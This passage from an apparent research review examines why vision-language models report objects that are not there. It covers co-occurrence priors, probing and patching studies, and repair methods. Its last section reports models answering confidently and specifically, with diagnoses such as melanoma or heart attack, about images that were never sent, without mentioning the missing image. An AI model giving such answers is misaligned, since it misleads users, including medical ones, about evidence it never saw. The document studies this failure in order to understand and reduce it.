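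A more direct count in the same study found that 20% of LLaVA's false objects, and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's, were the object that appeared most often in the training data with some object mentioned earlier in the description. But objects mentioned earlier are usually also in the image, so either the image or the preceding text could have led the model to add the false object. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) offers some evidence that the text was responsible. In descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images, hallucinations were more frequent in and around words whose probability hardly depended on the image, and they were often commonly paired objects.

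Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the model has not written anything yet. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark with four questions about each image. Three ask whether an object is there: one that is present, a random absent one, and an absent one that the scene suggests. The researchers chose the last by adding up each candidate's PMI with all the objects in the image and taking the highest-scoring candidate that was missing. For a baseball game, the random object was a statue and the suggested one was a baseball cap. The fourth question presupposed that the missing object was present, asking what logo appeared on the batter's cap.

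The table gives error rates for five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, on 3,000 images with objects from MSCOCO's annotations. The expectation effect is the second rate minus the first.

| Model | False alarms, random object | False alarms, expected object | Expectation effect | Accepted a false assumption in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 36.5 points | 93.7% |
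| InternVL3.5 | 5.9% | 35.1% | 29.2 points | 58.4% |
| Molmo | 14.4% | 38.8% | 24.4 points | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.8% | 18.5% | 15.7 points | 35.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.1% | 13.2% | 11.1 points | 40.7% |

All five models recognised more than 92% of the objects that were present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the errors about expected objects come more from learned co-occurrence than from poor vision.

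In the baseball example, though, the object detector reported a cap that a later check removed, so something in the picture evidently looked like a cap. Expected objects often resemble things that are there, so some of these false alarms may be misreadings that would never happen with a statue. Others may be correct, because the object was there and the automatic checks missed it.

The figures for false assumptions need similar care. Models clearly accept a question's false assumption that the batter wears a cap more readily than they mention a cap unprompted, and LLaVA-1.5 accepted such assumptions almost every time. But the benchmark's questions contained false assumptions only about expected objects. Without questions about unexpected ones, such as the logo on an absent statue, we can't tell how much of the error depends on plausibility and how much on a general tendency to go along with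 the question.

### Changing the prior without changing the image

All these comparisons are between different objects, which vary in size, shape and many other ways besides how expected they are. A better test would keep the picture the same and change only how expected the object is.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, came close to this, also using counts from real pretraining data. They computed PMI for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with text, and tested a CLIP vision encoder trained on the same data. They generated 200,000 images that each paired a familiar object with something else, and CLIP named the object more accurately when the pair had a higher PMI. The correlation was 0.97, which must describe averages over many images, because CLIP is either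 right or wrong about each one. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

Next they pasted a small picture of a second object into ordinary photographs. CLIP's accuracy on the unchanged main object differed by 10 points between the most and least usual pairings. When they trained CLIP further on pasted images, the gap on new pasted images shrank to 1 point, so training data affects how much a model depends on familiar pairs. But the extra training hardly changed the pattern on the generated images.

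These are mostly failures to recognise something that is there. The link to false reports comes from Qu and Xie's finding that LLaVA leaned towards answering "yes" to questions about strongly associated things, whatever the right answer was. Their results also suggest that some of the expectation is already in the vision encoder, before the language model generates any text.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, kept the whole image fixed and changed only the sentence. Their models had to fill a blank in a caption. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption asks what the women are playing. Without the picture, a model may well guess volleyball. The strength of that pull is

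linguistic prior = P(wrong guess | text) / [P(wrong guess | text) + P(correct word | text)]

where the probabilities come from the same model with the image withheld.

The researchers also measured what they call cross-modal coverage. People listed the visual facts that bear on the correct word and marked those the caption already stated. If a caption states four of five such facts, its coverage is 0.8. Coverage describes the caption given to the model, not the number of objects the model then describes. Across 2,839 items, all five models tested gave more wrong completions when the linguistic prior was stronger. Four also gave more correct completions when coverage was higher, but coverage made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL.

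To locate the errors, Fang and colleagues divided the task into four diagnostic stages, tested separately on a trained model. These don't correspond to stages of training or to known steps in the model's processing. For the beach picture, the questions in the first three stages are whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are playing soccer, and whether the women are playing volleyball. The second and third stages each have a matching question about the men. The fourth stage is filling the blank. The researchers compared items on which a model kept its wrong text-only guess after seeing the image with items on which it corrected the guess. Gemma 3 4B detected the right thing in 93% of the items it got wrong and 99% of those it corrected. At the third stage, it rejected the misleading relations in only 16% of the items it got wrong, against 60% of those it corrected. The gap at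 this stage was by far the largest on average across four models, at 34 points. That is partly built in, since a model that fills the blank with "volleyball" has in effect answered that the women are playing it.

The most informative cases are those where a model answered all the earlier questions about the visual facts correctly. In these cases, models still filled the blank wrongly in 2% to 7% of items with a linguistic prior below 0.99, and in 4% to 10% of items with a prior of 0.99 or more. All five models had a higher error rate in the second group, but the difference rests on few errors. One model, for example, made about one error in 43 items in the first group and ten in 99 in the second. Even against a prior of 0.99 or more, models completed at least 90% of these captions correctly.

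For the rewording experiment, Fang and colleagues made 100 pairs of captions for each model. Each new caption kept the meaning, the coverage and the correct answers to the earlier questions, but lowered the linguistic prior for the wrong word. In one case, a model's output described a man at a dinner table as holding corn. When the researchers moved "at the dinner table" to the start of the sentence, the output had him holding a baby. The linguistic prior for "corn" had fallen from 0.9963 to 0.8846, or from odds of about 269 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence from the picture is 100 to 1 for "baby". By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds gives about 2.7 to 1 for "corn" under the old wording and about 13 to 1 for "baby" under the new one.

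This is the best evidence here that text priors can cause errors rather than merely accompany them, because a hard-to-read picture cannot explain why the answer changed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge most of its limits. They chose the 500 pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common they are. Rewording also changes the surface of the sentence, and a matching set of rewordings that left the prior unchanged would show how often that alone changes an answer. The prior comes from the model's own text-only predictions, so the experiment connects errors to what the model learned but doesn't identify which training examples it learned this from.

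### Relations, attributes and counts

The same counting works for relations between objects, such as how often buses appear parked or how often a person with a bicycle is riding it. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) examines three kinds of pairing: one relation with another, a subject with a relation, and a relation with an object. In MSCOCO captions, a man swinging a bat is often also standing in dirt. LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to report a false relation if that relation often occurred alongside bat-swinging. It also reported that a person holding a hair dryer was drying her hair. When shown a cat in a soccer uniform, it answered yes when asked if a "soccer player" was kicking a ball, but answered correctly when the question said "cat".

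Models made more errors about relations than about objects. LLaVA-1.5 was right on 71% of the relation questions and 78% of comparable object questions, and three other models also did worse on relations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of relations in the training data, because MSCOCO captions average 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words. When the question marked two particular objects with coloured boxes and asked about the relation between them, accuracy fell to between 52% and 59%, not far above guessing. Co-occurrence is of little use for predicting these errors, since it may suggest that someone in the picture is riding a bicycle but not which of two people is riding it.

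Attributes are less regular. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, distinguish a language prior, where the question alone makes a false answer more probable than the true one, from an image prior, where the picture alone does so:

language prior: P(false answer | question) > P(true answer | question)

image prior: P(false answer | image) > P(true answer | image)

A joint prior conditions on both language and image. The test used yes/no questions in which the false statements were plausible and "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Accuracy on relations was 71% for statements favoured by the language prior and 64% for those favoured by the image prior. For scene descriptions, such as the weather or the type of place, it was 35% and 33%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The published rates imply that the model answered "yes" to about 96% of the false scene descriptions but only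 about 65% of the true ones. Accuracy on attributes was near chance because the model answered "no" to most statements, true or false, which a strong prior towards the expected attribute doesn't explain.

Some attribute errors go against the usual pairings. Park and colleagues describe a known bias in which a model shown a lemon and an eggplant calls the lemon purple. The training data is unlikely to pair lemons with purple. The colour comes from the eggplant, as if the model had encoded the objects and colours in the picture but not which colour belonged to which object.

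Counts of object pairs don't predict wrong numbers either. They may predict that a table has cups on it, but not whether there are three or four. Wrong numbers are more predictable when the usual number is part of the schema. In a small test by Wu and colleagues, a model said that a one-wheeled motorcycle had two wheels. General knowledge predicts that answer, though counts of object pairs would not include it. The same test included pictures in which two people seem to touch only because of how they line up, and three of four models got all of these wrong. A tendency to say "yes" could produce that result, since there were only about 20 images in total and the right answer was always "no".

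Errors on small or blurred objects are only partly predictable from training data. Whether a model misreads an object depends largely on how visible it is, which co-occurrence counts don't measure. The setting may still influence what the model takes the object for, so it might mistake a distant speck on a beach for a frisbee. Benchmarks may understate such errors. Wu and colleagues, for example, used only larger objects when they checked whether models could identify marked objects, because models could not reliably identify small ones.

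*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) shows that models struggle to compare pictures, but it is weak evidence about schemas. The researchers showed models two new images and asked which listed objects were in both. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, got 35% of the answers exactly right, and no model got much above 1% on a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene. Accuracy fell as the shared objects became more alike, which the researchers suggest may reflect co-occurrence in training. But they measured similarity between the objects' names, and similar things such as a football and a volleyball are also easy to confuse by eye. Their hallucination rate counts any wrongly chosen object, including one that is in one of the two pictures. They also arranged the objects arbitrarily, or at random in the computer-generated scenes, so the images often did not show an ordinary scene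 that could create an expectation.

### How much do the counts explain?

Two models with similar training data can hallucinate different objects. Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, compared MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, whose pretraining data overlapped but whose instruction data differed. On the same 2,000 MSCOCO images, the models' lists of their ten most frequent false objects had one object in common, and their top-twenty lists had nine. The lists were more alike for kitchens, where three of the top ten matched. MiniGPT-4 most often added clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl added people and cars. Given an aeroplane on a runway, one added a cloud and the other a person and a truck, all of which are plausible at an airport. The schema narrowed the choice, but something else about each model determined which plausible object it named.

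This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a few common objects account for about half of the errors in every model. Much of the conflict arises because their hit ratios cover only MSCOCO's 80 object types, which don't include clouds and sky, MiniGPT-4's most common errors. Datta and Sundararaman checked 100 of LLaVA's captions by hand and found that the usual word-matching method caught only 59% of the objects mentioned. The false objects it misses may follow different patterns. In their data, false objects outside the 80 types were less similar to MSCOCO's most frequent objects than those inside, though still somewhat similar.

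Researchers often take these counts from substitutes for a model's training data. OpenAI has not published the training data for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and the data behind leading commercial models is not public either. Qu and Xie had to train their own version of LLaVA to connect its answers to known captions. Khayatan and colleagues took their PMI values from the images they had labelled for the benchmark. Substitutes work fairly well because common pairings, such as chairs with tables, appear in almost any collection of photographs. For the same reason, a match between MSCOCO counts and a model's errors doesn't show that the model learned those errors from MSCOCO.

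HalluScope has equal numbers of questions about expected and random absent objects. Across the five models, 73% to 87% of false alarms were about the expected object, though the models correctly rejected that object in 55% to 87% of the images. These results suggest that someone who knew only the co-occurrence counts could make a good guess at which absent object a model would report, but would often be wrong about whether it would report one.

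## Does the model miss the evidence, or register it and answer otherwise?

Co-occurrence counts don't show what goes wrong inside a model. A model that reports a chair in the chairless dining room may have misread the image, perhaps by taking the shadow of a table leg for a chair. Or it may have registered that there was no chair and answered "yes" anyway. The first error calls for better vision, while the second calls for getting information the model already has into its answer. Researchers have attributed such errors to nearly every part of the model, from the vision encoder to the last layer.

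### A hidden object in a familiar photograph

One of the most direct arguments that models register the evidence comes from POPEv2, a successor to POPE with the same lead researcher. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 random photographs from MSCOCO's training images, which developers commonly use to train such models, and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. The object had to fill 5% to 25% of the picture, and where several qualified, the researchers chose the type they had used least. Human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. Each model then answered the same question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", about both the original photograph and the masked one.

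LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" for 95% of the visible objects but "no" for only 49% of the masked ones. Models from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2 families correctly answered "no" for 64% to 66% of the masked objects. In the Qwen2-VL family, the smallest model did so for 94%, the middle one for 78% and the largest for 64%, so a bigger language model did not prevent these errors. Models that process images at flexible resolutions did better than LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues concluded that visual perception matters more than model size on this test.

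They then used linear probes to look for where LLaVA-1.5 loses the information. A probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples, while the model stays unchanged. If the total correctly indicates whether new images contain a dog, the model's state contains that information in a form that is easy to read.

The researchers trained probes on ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and tested them on photographs in which a patch covered the dog. Inside the language model, probes on the image positions were right 100% of the time at first and 94.9% in the last layer. The model's answers were right 80.8% of the time. Only the output layer comes between the last hidden state and the answer, so the researchers concluded that the bias is mainly in that layer.

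The output layer gives every possible next token w a score,

score(w) = u_w · h

where h is the final hidden state at the last position in the text and u_w is a learned vector for that token. As further evidence, the researchers averaged these scores while the model captioned a picture containing a remote, a bed and a person. Absent objects that often occur with a remote, such as a TV and a laptop, scored higher than absent objects that do not.

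### Is the output layer at fault?

Each probe averaged the states over many positions, whereas the output layer receives only the state at the last one. Information about the dog could be present at the image positions in the final layer without having reached the last position, so the probe results don't show that the output layer received this information and failed to use it.

The test set is a bigger problem, because the dog was masked in all 177 photographs and the right answer was always "no". The probe was right on 168 and the model on 143, but a probe that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The researchers trained their probe on equal numbers of photographs with and without dogs, which would not bias it toward "yes", while LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too readily. That difference in bias could by itself produce the gap of 25 photographs. Dogs were also an easy case, since the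 model correctly answered "no" for 81% of masked dogs but only 49% of masked objects in general.

A black patch also hides the dog without showing an empty lawn, so someone could reasonably infer that there is a dog behind it. The patch may make a probe's task easier because it removes everything that looked like a dog, while a real dining room without chairs can still contain features that resemble parts of a chair, such as legs, shadows and cushions.

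The higher scores for the TV and the laptop don't show whether the bias comes from the output layer or the hidden state, because each score depends on both u_w and h. If the hidden state is already biased towards a TV, even a neutral output layer will give "TV" a high score.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the output layer with a method called Obliviate. They had the model describe its training images again and cut out the clauses that contained false objects. They then retrained only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters, to minimise

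loss = −log P(correct training text) + α log P(false clauses)

The first term makes correct text more probable, and the second makes the false clauses less probable. The constant α has to be small; at 0.05, the model sometimes began to repeat itself. The table shows POPEv2 results before and after the repair. The post-repair figures for visible objects, and all the values of d′ and c, follow from the published scores.

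| Model | Visible objects affirmed | Masked objects denied | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 1.7 → 1.9 | −0.9 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 1.9 → 1.9 | −0.5 → −0.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 2.5 → 2.7 | −0.5 → −0.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 2.0 → 2.3 | −0.6 → 0.1 |

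The repair mostly made the models more likely to deny that an object was present, whether it was masked or visible. LLaVA-1.5 denied far more masked objects, but it also denied 18% of the visible ones, up from about 5%. Its sensitivity improved only slightly, and LLaVA-NeXT's hardly changed. If the output layer had been discarding a clear signal, sensitivity would probably have improved more. The results for free descriptions are more encouraging. The share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a false object fell from 47% to 35%, and its informativeness rating on another benchmark did not fall.

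### What the vision encoder contributes

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP, on its own. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". The researchers applied this test to questions from POPE's random setting that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. CLIP was right 83% of the time, which they took as evidence that the language model causes most hallucinations.

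Their other figures suggest a different reading. The test's precision was 83.7% (the share of its "present" verdicts that were right) and its recall was 98.3% (the share of present objects it found), assuming the usual POPE convention that a positive is an object in the image. Together with the 83% accuracy, these figures imply that about 82% of the cases were objects in the image that LLaVA-1.5 had labeled absent. The rest were absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 had labeled present, and the encoder test was right on only about 15% of those. So the encoder seems to have detected objects that the full model missed, but it made most of the same false reports. This fits Qu and Xie's finding that CLIP itself depends on familiar pairings.

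Ren and colleagues also compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image. The divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. In one example, a larger LLaVA-1.5 model answered "seven" with or without a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs. The model's answers are evidently closer to its text-only expectations when it is wrong. But a weak or ambiguous signal from the image encoder would have the same effect, because the model would then answer from the text by default.

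Their remedy, NoLan, reduces the influence of those expectations without any retraining. For each possible token it computes

new score = score with image + α (score with image − score without image)

In the simple version, α is 1. Suppose "chair" scores 2 with the image and 3 without it, while "vase" scores 1.5 with the image and 0.5 without it. The new scores are 1 for "chair" and 2.5 for "vase", so the model now writes "vase". A second version makes α larger when the probabilities with and without the image are more alike. NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points. It amplifies whatever the image contributed, so it would help whether the visual signal is too weak or the text prior is too strong.

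Changing the encoder also changes the error rate. In *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 had an average POPE accuracy of 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. Every way of degrading the visual signal lowered the score. This is causal evidence that vision quality matters, but accuracy combines false reports with missed objects, so it doesn't show how much each changed.

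### Do text directions overwrite the image?

After the encoder, the image vectors must be put into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training makes the image vectors too similar to text. They collected the vectors for tokens in a large set of captions and found the directions along which those vectors vary most. The top few directions were nearly the same for captions from different datasets. In the early and middle layers of the language model, the image vectors overlapped heavily with the space of text vectors, mostly along these top directions.

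The researchers subtracted the top directions from each image vector v:

v′ = v − Σᵢ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ

where m is the average text vector and the kᵢ are the directions, each of length 1. Linear probes for MSCOCO's 80 object types then did better at every layer. The researchers infer that text patterns had been masking visual details.

However, "overwrites" is too strong a word. Subtracting directions cannot add information about the image, and any linear probe that works on v′ has an equivalent that works on v. The original vectors therefore still contained the details, though they may have been harder to extract for a probe trained on limited data or for the rest of the model.

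The repair, subtracting the text directions, reduced schema-consistent errors. On pictures selected because they contained a dining table but lacked common companions such as a person, a cup or a bottle, it cut false reports of the missing objects by more than half on average. In general descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL's share of captions with a false object fell from 35% to 30%. The share of real objects it named stayed at about 67%, so the improvement didn't come from naming less. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of faulty captions fell from 53% to 46%, but the share of real objects it named also fell, from 78% to 75%.

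### Does the model look away when it names a false object?

At each layer of a language model, attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. If a model wrote "chair" from learned associations, one might expect it to give the image less weight at that word than at a word for something in the picture. Earlier studies reported this pattern and used it to detect hallucinations.

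In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) analysed LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that the link between false objects and low attention to the image depends on how one averages. Attention to the image fell as a description went on, and false objects tended to come late, which lowers their average across all positions. At most individual positions, though, false objects received as much attention as real ones or more.

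An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose real objects receive 10 units of attention early in a description and 4 late, while false objects receive 11 and 5. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 20% of the false ones do, real objects average 8.8 units and false ones 6.2. The false objects receive more attention at each stage but less on average, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

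Repetition explains most of the remaining difference in attention between real and false objects. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again. Descriptions often mention real objects again but usually mention a false object only once. So at a given position, a larger share of the false mentions are first mentions, which raises their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues separated first mentions from later ones, the difference largely disappeared. Average attention is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored the image when it added the chair.

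They built a detector that handles these factors explicitly. One part estimates the probability f that an object is real from internal signals, after training on data in which position and repetition are uninformative. The other estimates the probability g from position and repetition alone. The detector multiplies their odds:

odds that the object is real = f/(1 − f) × g/(1 − g)

This again applies Bayes' rule, using the object's place in the description to set the prior. The detector was correct for 90% of objects, compared with about 84% for calling every object real. The researchers used it to choose between possible descriptions or to mark false objects for another model to delete. On average, 19% of the resulting captions still contained a false object. That figure was 22% when the detector lacked detailed attention signals and 36% when it lacked position and repetition. Much of the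 detector's success therefore came from facts about the text that are weak evidence of how the model processed the image.

A related problem affects the earlier finding that words for false objects often depend little on the image. According to *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, the same is true of most words for real objects. Predictable words normally depend little on the image, whether or not they are correct.

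### Readable in the middle layers

*CLOSE* (2026) provides better evidence that models hold information their answers don't reflect. It applies a linear scorer to the hidden state at each object's mention and asks the model whether the object is there. The scorer worked best on hidden states from about halfway through the network. Among objects to which the model gave a similar probability of "yes", its answers separated real objects from false ones with a score of 0.50 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the hidden states raised the score to between 0.65 and 0.86.

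Unlike the dog probe, this test included both real and false objects, so a constant answer could not do well. It is good evidence that hidden states contain useful information that the answer lacks, but it's less clear what that information is. The state at a word can also reflect how late the word comes and whether it has appeared before, the factors that confounded the attention studies.

Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a middle layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used it to examine 200 errors from each of three models, all made on POPE's adversarial questions. In 69% to 91% of the errors, the right answer was the top choice in at least one middle layer.

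The evidence that the models register the truth differs sharply between the two kinds of error. When a model wrongly denied a real object, the logit lens showed a middle layer favouring "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it falsely reported an absent object, a middle layer favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" for almost any question would produce the same split. The 5% figure is firmest for LLaVA-1.5, since the counts of error types elsewhere in the paper imply that Qwen2.5-VL had a middle-layer "no" in 18 of its 42 false reports of absent objects.

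### A readable fact may still go unused

Researchers can use a probe to extract a fact from a model's internal state, but this doesn't show that the model uses the fact. To test whether it does, they change the state and see whether the answer changes. The usual method is activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another.

Zhang copied middle-layer states from questions a model had answered correctly into questions it had got wrong. This corrected the wrong answer in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL, and at most one of 50 at any single location for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the answer readable in the middle layers has no causal effect on the final one.

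The design can't support that conclusion, because the two questions in each pair had opposite correct answers. When a model wrongly answered "no", the copied state came from a question whose correct answer was "no". Even if that state controlled the answer, copying it would have reinforced the wrong "no".

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, ran a more informative experiment using pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Across ten models, the visible colour could be decoded with linear probes about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". In nine of the models, the researchers then replaced internal states with those from a picture of the object in its usual colour, such as a yellow banana. Replacing the states at every token position changed 60% to 84% of the outputs from the visible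 colour to the usual one. Replacing only those at the image positions had nearly as large an effect in most models, while replacing only the one at the last position changed 0% to 1% of outputs.

So models do use the colour information at the image positions, and a patch at a single position can miss it. The probe results also suggest that models sometimes register the true colour but answer with a different one. This may not apply to missing objects, because no single part of an image shows that a chair is absent in the way that a banana's skin shows that it is blue. To register the absence, a model has to rule out every place where a chair could be.

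Other experiments confirm that models use some of the facts that probes can read. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), replacing the states that probes read best with an average state made four models worse at naming the colours and shapes in diagrams. However, *From Perception to Integration* (2026) finds that the layers where a fact is easiest to read are not always the ones where changing it has the most effect.

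### Circuits that push towards "yes"

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied patching directly to absent objects. They added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce five models to guessing, then restored one component at a time to its state in the normal run. The effect of a component is

effect = Δ(component restored) − Δ(noisy run)

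where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. Components that had a larger effect when the model correctly said "no" formed what the researchers call the grounding pathway, mostly in the middle and later layers. Those with a larger effect when it falsely said "yes" formed the hallucination pathway, mostly in the early layers and near the ends of the network.

In all five models, restoring grounding components on average favoured the correct answer in the first group of cases and the false answer in the second. Liu and colleagues infer that language expectations had redirected the components that carry visual evidence, and that the evidence itself was neither missing nor weak. But restoring part of a normal run should push the model towards that run's answer, which in the second group was wrong. The same reversal would appear if the encoder had misread the visual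 input and the grounding components had passed on that misreading accurately.

The suppression experiment is stronger evidence. Turning down the hallucination components reduced false reports by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Turning down the same number of random components did not help, so these particular components contribute to the errors. Some of the benefit may again come from caution. For LLaVA-v1.6, false reports fell from 5% to 3% but overall accuracy stayed the same, so the model must have denied more real objects. Suppression also reduced errors about relations by 36% to 47% in three models, but it had little effect on errors about attributes in most models. This fits the earlier evidence that co-occurrence predicts false attributes less well.

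Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, propose another location. They compared a model's average internal state for a hallucinated caption with its state for a corrected caption of the same image. A few directions accounted for much of the difference, and weakening them in the deeper layers reduced hallucinations in three models. However, the two captions contain different words, so some of these directions may reflect only what each caption says.

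Repairs to the image vectors, the early components, the deeper layers and the output layer have all reduced false reports. These repairs can't all be acting where the error starts. An expectation that enters early affects everything after it, so weakening it at any later point could help. A successful repair therefore shows only that the expectation passes through the point where the repair was applied.

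*See, Think, Use* (2026) avoids the question of location by testing the model's outputs instead of its internal states. The model marks what it finds with boxes. On questions about object presence, its answers followed those boxes across pairs of images that differed in the relevant evidence. A hidden "no" is also rare in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. Together, these findings suggest that when a model reports the missing chair, it has more often misread the image than read it correctly and answered otherwise. The *CLOSE* results are the main reason to think this is not the whole explanation, since they show that hidden states can help flag false objects that the model confirms.

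## Do models fill in missing or unusual scenes as people do?

If someone asks about the chairs in a photograph but forgets to attach it, any details the model gives about them must come from the question and from what it learned in training, rather than from misreading the image. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 1 without an image, so the posterior equals the prior. Missing images are therefore an unusually direct way to study what models expect. They also occur in practice, for example when an upload fails.

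### Describing an image that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without the images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the time without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. In the companies' own chat apps, the models pointed out the missing image more often, but they did so much less often when the message began with "Number of attachments: 1".

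The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with its textbook features.

Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model might report a chair that isn't in the photograph it was given. In a mirage, the basic error is to treat a missing image as present, and the details may be true. GPT-5 reported that a chest X-ray it had never received showed nothing acutely wrong, which could well be true of the X-ray that a user meant to send. A model could avoid every mirage by noticing that there is no image, so the distinction matters for prevention. It is less useful for explaining where the details come from, because the same expectations could produce both the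 imaginary kidney and the extra chair.

The 60% figure depends on an automated judge that checked only whether an answer expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) later compared a similar judge with human labels in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. The judge flagged 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the answers it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. Their test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and the judge also flagged answers that correctly described a wrong image. This error can't occur when there is no image, so the 60% figure is probably less inflated than their result suggests.

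Models often answer correctly when they imagine a missing image. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 61.5% of the time with the images and 44% without them. Across four models and six benchmarks, models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that was right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. But MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so 44% is far better than chance. People can do this too. In Steyvers and Hemmer's study, participants who had seen no photographs could still list the contents of a typical kitchen fairly accurately.

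Those people knew they were guessing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the model answers in a separate, more cautious way when it has been told to guess. But the evidence comes from one model, and the new instruction also asked it to explain its choice, which may have affected the result.

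### What kind of image does a model imagine?

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way multimodal models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer to a question about an image. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores every image has an average loss that is higher by

extra loss = I(answer; image | question)

This is the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. Suppose the wording of a yes/no question makes "yes" 95% likely and the image determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds an average of 0.29 bits to the loss per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording made both answers equally likely. So training penalises a model for ignoring images, but only slightly when the answers are easy to guess from the question.

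Ordinary training has no penalty at all for answering when the image is missing, because the training data contains no such cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model then behaves as if it were averaging over the images that would normally accompany the question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

where the sum runs over possible images. Statisticians call this kind of filling in imputation. The last term depends on the training images, and the researchers argue that people mostly collect images that show something worth seeing. If so, the imagined image should lean towards noteworthy findings.

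This would explain one of the stranger results in *Mirage*. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide without supplying any of the images, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. It often diagnosed heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas.

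Most moles are harmless, so a model that filled in the typical mole would rarely diagnose melanoma. But melanomas may be fairly common among the moles in medical image collections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the moles on people's skin are harmless, while the training images are 40% harmless moles, 35% melanomas and 25% other cancers. A model that filled in diagnoses at the rates in its training images would then diagnose cancer in 60% of its answers. It would still be following a schema, but one for pictures of moles. The difference hardly matters for dining rooms, because chairs are common both in the rooms and in pictures of them.

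Ahmed and colleagues simplify their formula by assuming that the model imagines only the most likely image. With the same numbers, the model would then call the mole harmless every time. Gemini 3 Pro instead gave a range of diagnoses, which fits the full average better.

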